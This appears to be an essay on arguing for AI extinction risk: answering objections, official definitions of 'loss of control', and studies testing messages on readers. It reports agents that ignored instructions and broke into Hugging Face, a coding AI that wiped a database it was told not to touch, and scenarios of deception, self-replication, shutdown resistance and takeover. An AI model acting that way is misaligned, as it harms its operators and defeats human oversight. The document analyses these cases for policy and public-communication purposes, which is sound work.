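Scott Alexander has complained about people who point to one fear that came to nothing, such as overpopulation or coffee, and conclude that AI will be fine too. He notes that people also failed to worry enough about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and he admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows only that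 a confident expert was wrong once.

The objection is more reasonable as a claim about averages. Most predictions that the world will end have come from people with bad reasons, so a stranger who makes another one deserves some suspicion at first. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks, quotes a newspaper report in which critics said that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

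A common reply to the objection that past predictions of extinction were wrong is that nobody would be around to record a correct one. This is true, and it makes our survival so far weaker evidence than it looks. But it doesn't vindicate the people who made those predictions, many of whom named a date or a cause that turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, some of which came true.

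The failure of past predictions of doom is a good reason to ask for evidence about AI in particular. Once a speaker has given some, the listener learns more by examining it than by counting failed predictions. If the speaker says only "everyone is going to die", the listener has only those failed predictions to judge the claim by.

### "It's too far off"

The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". At one symposium, according to the Future of Life Institute, he used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars.

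Ng's joke rested on a technical judgment. In an interview reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he saw no realistic path to such dangers from the work people were doing at the time. Stanford GSB (2017) reports his view that machines might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if they ever did. A system can be dangerous without being sentient, so sentience is the wrong test, but many of his listeners would have agreed that the danger was far off.

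Turing thought in 1951 that machines more intelligent than us might arrive within a millennium, and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He compared it with the chance that pigs or rats might replace us, which doesn't trouble us because we have lived with them for a long time and they haven't become much cleverer. Turing and Ng could have disagreed about whether to worry even if they had agreed about the dates.

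Progress since then has greatly weakened the Mars comparison. Companies now sell agents that work on their own for long periods. In Field's survey, published in 2025, 42 percent of experts still agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, but Field defined it as AI better at science than the best human scientists. Only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce it.

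Ng has changed his emphasis. By October 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), he was talking about a "doom myth" in the tech industry. In a statement to the US Senate, he complained that the media amplify sensational claims about hypothetical harms.

The "not yet" objection is still correct in one sense. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the latest International AI Safety Report finds today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people took the limits of current systems as enough to show that nobody need worry now. That follows only if we could prepare quickly once the danger became obvious. The danger from AI may not build up visibly over generations, as overpopulation on Mars would.

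"AI keeps surprising people" is not enough of a reply to the objection that the danger is far off, because progress could also turn out slower than expected. The speaker needs to compare how long we may have with how long preparation takes. If an international agreement would take fifteen years to negotiate, talks would have to start within five years to be ready for a danger twenty years away. A listener can dispute either number, but the discussion is then about whether there is enough time to prepare.

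### "It distracts from present harms"

This is the most common kind of objection if you count everyone who said other problems matter more. Among those who disagreed in the Rethink Priorities survey, 43.3 percent of the younger half gave this reason, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Many mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Others mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which it includes, and thought AI didn't belong beside them.

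The third argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is about present harms from AI itself, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If so, the talk distracts from the harm AI is doing to people now.

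For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from anything. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. These examples show that lawmakers can attend to present harms, but they are too few to show that talk of extinction never draws attention away from those harms. The paper acknowledges that there may be some trade-offs.

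The evidence about ordinary readers is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction throughout.

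One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment didn't find it again. The experiments measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show how a parliament spends its time.

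The objection is strongest when it is about institutions like that, because a committee that spends its session on superintelligence can't spend the same session on facial recognition. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries have set the priorities. It argues that their emphasis on existential risk encourages investment while ignoring people who are already suffering, and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that predates today's chatbots. Neither the survey experiments nor California's deepfake laws answer this objection.

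Some people object that attention to a possible AI catastrophe distracts from the harms AI is causing now. The standard reply, "We can do both," doesn't address the limits on budgets and committee time. A better reply names a measure that helps with both, such as requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems and to report serious failures. Another is that the two subjects overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse.

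Calling the larger danger a distraction also assumes that it is unlikely. People rarely say that long-term climate policy distracts from tomorrow's heatwave, because nearly everyone accepts that the climate is changing. A speaker can agree that present harms are real and then ask how likely catastrophe would have to be before it deserved some of the attention. Someone can also reject the argument for catastrophe and still want action. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the labs' central idea but wants somebody to intervene in how they pursue it.

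### "How, exactly?"

Nearly a quarter of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. In its explainer, Axios asks how it could, and answers that a rogue AI might evade oversight, copy itself, develop biological weapons or cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack. This list accurately summarizes what people fear, but it doesn't explain step by step how any of these could lead to extinction.

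Many speakers refuse to describe how an AI could cause a catastrophe. They say that a smarter mind would find a way we can't foresee, just as you can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves but know you will lose. This is probably the most common reply that is too short. We know that grandmasters beat amateurs from thousands of games that started from equal positions. A grandmaster with only a king can't beat an amateur with a king and queen. The listener is asking what resources the AI would have, and speakers who give this reply assume it would have enough.

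It's better to describe one route to catastrophe and say that it's an example: "Armies and companies put AI in charge of drones, factories and laboratories because it does the work better, and one day it stops taking orders." The listener may answer that no army would do that, which gives you both something specific to argue about. They may also think that refuting the example refutes the whole case, so it helps to have a second route that works differently, such as an engineered disease.

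### Words that invite objections

A writer can prevent some objections by wording the argument differently. Each change below has a condition, because rewording to avoid an objection may also remove something the argument needs.

| Wording | Objection it invites | Alternative | Fair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minds" | "Machines aren't conscious." | "AI that acts on its own" | you can show that companies are building AI to act without supervision |
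| "smarter than us" | "So what? Professors don't run the world." | "better than us at business, hacking and persuasion" | you can defend this larger claim |
| "nobody knows how to steer them" | "Then switch them off." | "...and we may come to depend on them" | you can explain why people would |
| "extinction" | "How, exactly?" | "losing control for good" | you don't go back to extinction later |
| "are building" | "That's centuries away." | "are trying to build" | your demand doesn't depend on a date |
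| "a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war" | "Climate change matters more." | "deserves more attention than it gets" | more attention is all you're asking for |

Replacing "minds" barely weakens the argument, since it never depended on consciousness. Replacing "extinction" changes the conclusion. That is worthwhile for someone who thinks permanent loss of control is bad enough, but someone who mainly fears that everyone will die still has to address whether that would happen. A speaker can leave out the date when calling for more research, but needs it when calling for a law this year.

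Some people objected that the 2023 statement left out climate change, but it's unclear whether adding it would please more people than it annoyed. Two readers of the Rethink Priorities results disagreed about this, and neither had data. One thought the omission had been the statement's biggest problem. The other expected the addition to annoy people on the right, as well as people on the left who would think it belittled climate change. A speaker can avoid the problem by not ranking AI against anything else.

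With these changes, the running example might become: "Companies are trying to build AI that can run things better than we do. Nobody can reliably control it, and we may depend on it too much to switch it off." This version includes a reason the off switch might fail and leaves out minds and extinction. But it has no timeline, so a speaker who wants action soon still has to answer Ng's objection.

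## Wording the risk for governments and official reports

Governments also prefer "losing control" to "extinction". A writer might choose it to avoid one listener's objection, but officials need wording that dozens of other governments will sign or that a court can apply. Officials now usually call the danger in the running example "loss of control", though the term's meaning varies widely between documents.

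Officials in other fields used the phrase "loss of control" before it was applied to AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked up its other meanings in a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In road safety it can mean that a car swings away from the path its driver intended. In nuclear power it can mean an explosion like the one at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. This history probably helps officials write about the risk from AI without sounding prophetic.

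### From Bletchley to Brussels

Before Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government's paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) said the summit would deal with risks such as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". The summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The change may have come from negotiation or just from a drafter's taste. "Issues" is milder than "loss", and the new phrase does not specify whose control is in question.

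The Bletchley Declaration represents 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The governments wrote that these risks "may arise", and that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They didn't define "catastrophic". A commenter on a forum post, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the wording doesn't go as far as AI takeover or everyone dying, and graded it "maybe B+". The governments resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be open about their plans, but set no deadlines or penalties.

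EU lawmakers then put the Bletchley phrase almost word for word into *Recital 110* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Recitals set out the lawmakers' reasons. According to the guide *Recitals*, they are not binding, but judges and regulators turn to them when the meaning of a binding article is unclear. The lawmakers were cautious here too, writing only that "international approaches" had identified a need to pay attention to the risk. The largest harm they described is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

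The word "loss" returned in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts appointed by the European Commission had finished by July 2025. Companies can follow the Code to meet their obligations under the Act. An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, draws on Recital 110 and lists four risks. One is loss of control, which in the Code means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess these four risks and look for others as well.

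A company that signs the Code has to write scenarios for each risk, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before putting the model on the EU market. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess it again. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply either way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

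The Code also comes closer to the long argument than the Bletchley text does. It lists ways people might lose control of a model, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals and "power-seeking behaviour". Its glossary counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for loss of control, but it asks signatories to settle doubts about the appendix in light of how probable and severe the harm is.

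### Fifty people in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk". It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An incident that killed 51 people would be terrible, but far less severe than the end of human control. The statement "California law recognizes catastrophic risk from AI" is therefore true, but readers could easily think it refers to the more severe outcome.

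The same law uses "loss of control" without defining it. If loss of control of one of the largest models causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

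US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which is so broad that, read literally, it covers a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. An AI system qualifies if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", goes beyond the scope its operators intended, or meets any of several other criteria, only the last of which mentions harm to humanity.

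The policy statement in the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is about hardening computer systems against "external threats" and stopping adversaries from stealing American inventions. It attributes the danger to hostile people and doesn't mention models that their own makers can't control.

### The scientists' definition

The International AI Safety Report sets a much higher bar. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues thought this left open the case in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes that case.

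The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says more than the government texts about how likely loss of control is, though it gives no number. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that some of the experts consider it implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Today's systems can't cause it, and according to Computer Weekly the report finds too little evidence to say when or how later ones might. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown.

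A fair description of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is "an expert report that governments asked for". The countries at Bletchley commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. People sometimes cite the report as the view of the world's governments, which is wrong because the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

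The table compares these texts. It leaves out the executive order, since its statement of policy doesn't address the risk.

| Text | Who loses control of what | AI acting alone, or misuse? | How bad | How likely | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not stated | Acting against human intent; misuse is listed separately | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "May arise" | Promises to cooperate |
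| Recital 110 of the EU AI Act | Not stated | Same as Bletchley | Up to a city, for a chain reaction | Models "could" pose it | None by itself, but it guides how courts read the Act |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Humans, of a model | Mostly the AI itself; misuse is mainly under other headings | No minimum | The company has to estimate it | Signatories assess it and reduce it to an acceptable level |
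| California SB 53, 2025 | The developer or user, of a very large model | The AI evades control; help with weapons is listed separately | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion for a "catastrophic risk"; one injury for a reportable loss of control | "Foreseeable and material" for a "catastrophic risk" | Large developers publish safety plans; developers report incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Designers or operators, of an AI system | The AI itself | No harm needed for most items | The Department of Energy would evaluate it | None unless Congress passes it |
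| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Everyone, of one or more systems | The AI itself | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Experts disagree widely; today's systems can't | None |

### One attack, four definitions

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the choice of definition matters. About 700 of OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions and broke into another company's systems.

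Under the EU Code, this case looks like a clear example of people being unable to reliably direct a model. It also fits the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because the agents went beyond the scope their operators had set. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control.

California's law is the hardest to apply. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the attack probably wasn't a reportable "loss of control" under it. A prosecutor might try the provision about deceiving the developer, but would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to get around its controls, that the test wasn't designed to elicit the deception, and that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

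So "OpenAI lost control of its agents" is true in the ordinary sense and under two of the four definitions. The International AI Safety Report warns about a different scenario, although the attack may be evidence that the report's scenario is more likely.

### Three very different situations

"Loss of control" now covers at least three situations. One is a brief malfunction, such as the case Stix and colleagues mention of a coding AI that wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything. Another is a slow handover, in which people pass decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. The third is a permanent takeover. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a similar range, from present-day risks to existential ones and from an AI that rapidly copies itself beyond its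 makers' control to gradual disempowerment. They try to organize these risks using a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control.

Official definitions are weakest on the slow handover, in which people gradually give up control to AI. California's "evading the control" applies only if the model does something to escape, so it leaves out a bank that depends so heavily on an AI that nobody dares switch it off. The EU wording is better here because it covers people losing the ability to shut a model down even if the model doesn't resist. The House of Lords Library, which writes briefings for the upper house of the British parliament, says experts disagree about when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk. "Active" separates cases where the AI undermines control from cases where people stop exercising it.

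This breadth makes the phrase useful in diplomacy. A government that fears extinction and one that is thinking of a runaway trading program can both sign a text about "issues of control" without having to persuade each other. The Lords briefing could be more specific because it was written for members of parliament and didn't need twenty-eight other signatures. It mentions that some experts think loss of control could be an existential risk if AI had power over weapons or financial systems.

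### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to fix the ambiguity by dividing loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. From these 12 they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
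- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

Apollo puts the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. It took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the nation and adjusted it for inflation. A model that evaded its developer and did $1.2 billion of damage could therefore be a catastrophic risk in California but only a deviation on Apollo's scale.

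Stix and colleagues intended to grade each scenario by its severity (how many people it hurts and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to stop). It makes sense to grade these separately, because a leak of everyone's medical records might be very severe but over in a minute, while a harmless program that is hard to stop might run for years. But they found persistence hard to measure, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore has two axes but only one measurement per scenario, and it can't distinguish the leak from the program.

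The least damaging of the 12 plotted scenarios causes about $30 billion of damage, so none of them counts as a deviation. That degree is based instead on a government threshold and on incidents like the wiped database. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, which is counted as about $550 trillion of damage.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out human disempowerment, the outcome that many people in this debate fear most after extinction. Stix and colleagues put it outside their scope because it is so uncertain. If AI systems took over permanently and ran a thriving economy, the economic damage might be zero or less, even though humans would have lost control. The scale works well for a homeland security department, which has to compare AI with hurricanes, but it would work badly for a treaty meant to keep humans in charge.

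The report's practical advice doesn't depend on the scale. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting where an AI works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. A coding agent with read-only access to a database can't wipe it, whatever its goals. They also argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because systems with a lot of power would still have ordinary malfunctions. They think society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, but they give no probabilities, so readers can't easily tell how worried to be about each degree.

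### What the wording gains and costs

The main advantage is that governments could act without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Under the EU Code, a signatory whose executives think AI takeover is nonsense still has to assess the risk of loss of control and justify its conclusion. This resembles Shlegeris's suggestion that AI developers should have to show that the risk is low, though under the Code each company makes the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

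A broad definition of loss of control is also useful in a reporting rule. If companies only had to report a loss of control that nobody could reverse, the reports would come too late to help. Aviation laws cover near misses for a similar reason. The stricter definition suits a scientific report that estimates the chance of the worst outcome, because counting every chatbot that failed to follow an instruction would make the estimate meaningless.

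Problems start when someone switches between the two meanings of "loss of control." Suppose a campaigner writes, "Loss of control is already happening, and experts warn it could end humanity." The first half is true if the wiped database counts, and the second half is true if the term means a permanent loss. Each half has a respectable source, but together they suggest that the end of humanity has begun. The official vocabulary makes it easy to shift between a weak claim and a strong one by accident. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition will lead people to raise false alarms, and that officials will miss real warning signs because they don't know what to look for.

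Vague wording also leaves out the reason for concern, which a short case needs. "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is close in meaning to "nobody knows how to steer them", but a listener who doubts the first phrase can't tell what to disagree with, because it makes no clear claim about goals, power or dependence. An official who reads it might fund research, test models, or do nothing, and each would be consistent with the text.

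A writer can still cite governments accurately in a short case: "In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident." This supports the claim that worrying about AI is respectable, but not any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It would also be wrong to attribute the word "extinction" to the governments.

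### A checklist for one clause

These questions are for anyone who drafts a clause about loss of control, or who has to decide what an existing one means.

1. Who has to lose control? It could be one user, the company, a government or everybody.
2. What do they lose control of? Losing one copy of a model is different from losing every copy, or a power grid that runs on it.
3. Does the AI have to resist or escape, or does it also count if people depend on it too much to turn it off?
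4. Can people regain control, how quickly, and at what cost?
5. How much harm does the clause require, and does the harm have to happen before anyone must act?
6. Whose estimate of the likelihood is it, and is it about today's systems or future ones?
7. What must somebody do, by when, and who checks? "Resolve" and "encourage" usually mean that nobody has to do anything.
8. What does the clause imply about the wiped database, the attack on Hugging Face, and a prosperous world that AI runs without asking us? If the answer to any of these is absurd, the wording needs to change.

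For example, a reporting clause might read, "A developer must notify the regulator within 24 hours if it cannot stop or correct a model within one hour, whether because the model evades its controls or because stopping it would endanger the public." The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and a power company would certainly want to dispute it, but the clause is specific enough that the company would know what it was disputing.

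## Testing a short case on readers

A short case needs testing on readers, because the writer already knows the long argument and can't easily imagine not knowing it. Several groups have run such tests, and their results appear to conflict, mostly because the groups measured different things.

A text can change at least four things in a reader:

- *Belief* is how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is, or how much it worries them.
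- *Support for a policy* is whether they want, say, a law that requires outside tests.
- *Willingness to act* is whether they would sign a petition or write to a politician.
- *Understanding* is whether they can say what the argument claims and what would make it fail.

Perceived risk and support for regulation don't always rise together. Roniger, who studied the emotional tone of messages about AI risk, noted that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but supported regulation less.

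### Belief

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, including 500 in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Across the polls, the starting average was 24 percent.

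In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in a later round, estimates rose overall. These were separate rounds, and the first was very small, but a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The way people entered their answers mattered too. Those who clicked buttons for ranges started with much lower estimates, perhaps because buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of them may not have changed their minds at all.

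One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may have found it convincing as an argument about music. "How compelling was this?" is therefore a poor question to rely on. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy", and the ranking of individual arguments deserves particular caution. If the 500 people were spread evenly, each argument had about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them.

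The change was much larger at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from a moderator and the audience for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50 to 70 percent. But people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

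Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts may have seen flaws in the talk, or they may already have known its arguments.

The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. The surveys had no control group and no later follow-up. Soares wrote up the results with the moderator, Greg Kestin. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

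Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid 100 Americans to read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and analyzed the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The researchers had public funding from the United States and South Korea and no stake in the argument for catastrophe. After reading, participants saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they worried more about losing control of AI, partly because the questions on that topic differed before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. Still, the result suggests that a text can make people view AI less favorably without convincing them of its main point.

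This part of the study also lacked a group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments included such a group, and headlines about catastrophe raised concern only slightly. The best evidence is therefore that a short text changes belief a little.

### Support for a policy

The pilot study in Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* seems to show much more. In it, 100 people each read one of four texts. One cited worried experts, one explained literal-minded goals and instrumental convergence, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. After about three minutes, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophe, and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

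But Wilson asked people to report how their own views had changed, and offered them three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family, and no control group read an unrelated text. He says openly that he wants to build a mass movement. The story about gradual loss of control did best on both questions, but the differences between the texts could easily be chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). People also spent about four minutes on the survey with the story, compared with a minute and a half on the one with the text about experts.

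Engagious, a research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order for the message:

1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children.
2. The attack on Hugging Face.
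3. Future dangers, first from people who use AI and then from AI itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as federal testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second round used the Hugging Face attack instead, which most participants hadn't heard of, and Engagious reports a sizable effect. But the new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious doesn't describe testing the same material in a different order, so its results support including a real event more than they support the order used. It also doesn't say how many people took part or who funded the tests.

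Its most useful finding is that participants in the first round supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Polls also find broad support. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent said that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled. A short case can't raise 86 percent support by much. It might make voters care more about the measure, or keep supporting it after they hear its downsides, but an agree-or-disagree question doesn't measure either effect.

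### Willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Both lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

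This method only ranks messages against each other. If every reader found a message about extinction alarming and a message about their own child more alarming, the extinction message would lose every time. The survey had no control group or earlier measurement, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. It also didn't test whether a message would get people to act, for example by signing something. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be a weak one for getting people to act.

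Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously. They hope public anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to audits and testing rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they admit it might lead only to parental controls. A writer who follows their advice makes a different argument from the one in the running example, and that argument gives readers no particular reason to fear losing control of AI.

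### Understanding

Length had little effect on readers' concern in *Study Report*, a survey by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated how much 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. A random half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

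That is encouraging for anyone with room for only one sentence, but the 0.14 is an average over all 16 problems, from deepfakes to the suffering of AI systems. It doesn't show the longer text's effect for superintelligence, where the text added an argument about why a machine that wants money would resist being stopped. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 and handing over more and more control to AI ranked seventh, though the gaps between the middle-ranked concerns were small. Travis M. also didn't test whether the longer text made people better able to explain the problem.

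None of these studies compared how well readers understood the different texts. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Hou and colleagues tested understanding with nine questions, but used the test to exclude 85 of their 900 participants.

Their main experiment is still useful for choosing words. The other 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in humanlike terms, such as saying that models "think". This wording made little or no difference to their views. So replacing "minds" with "AI" in the running example would probably not make it much less persuasive, though the effect could be larger in an argument than in an explanation.

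### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Estimated probability of catastrophe | The person's earlier answer, and a decoy argument | About 570 Americans |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same, plus confidence and priority | The person's earlier answer | 89 people who came to a book event |
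| Hou and colleagues, warning texts | Views on AI's impact, testing and loss of control | The person's earlier answers | 97 paid readers |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about catastrophe and present harms | Readers of other headlines or none | 10,800 Americans and Britons |
| Wilson | Self-reported change in concern and support for regulation | Three other texts | 80 paid readers, 20 friends and family |
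| Engagious | Reactions to a script, and support for six measures | An earlier script | Focus groups of unstated size |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people found most compelling | 17 other messages | 1,063 Americans |
| Travis M. | Concern about 16 problems | Shorter descriptions | 403 Americans |

One text could produce most of these results at once. It could raise the average estimate by a point, lead four in five readers to say it had made them more concerned, and still do worse than a message about children. None of the studies in the table checked whether an effect lasted, so their results show only readers' first reactions.

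How well appeals to experts work depends heavily on the question readers are asked. They did worst in the AI Impacts test. In Wilson's pilot they came second for concern and last for regulation, and in the Engagious test they persuaded only liberals. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested a likely reason for the poor result there. The argument said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and many people had already given a higher number, so they moved down toward 5. Wilson's text also mentioned a 5 percent chance, but he didn't ask for a number, so his readers had no earlier estimate to lower.

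Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when a speaker had less evidence to point to. Existential risk might rank higher now, but no one listed in the table has repeated the survey.

### A test a writer can run

The easiest test is to read the text to five people who don't know the subject, ask each to repeat the argument in their own words, and note what they add. If three of them say that the AI "will hate us", the wording needs revising.

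A small organization can run a proper experiment. Suppose you want to know whether the running example works better when it states a hidden premise. Version A is "Companies are building minds smarter than us, and nobody knows how to steer them." Version B is "Companies are building AI that pursues its own plans, and nobody can reliably choose what it will want." A control group reads an equally short text about AI and music. The survey software randomly assigns people to the three groups.

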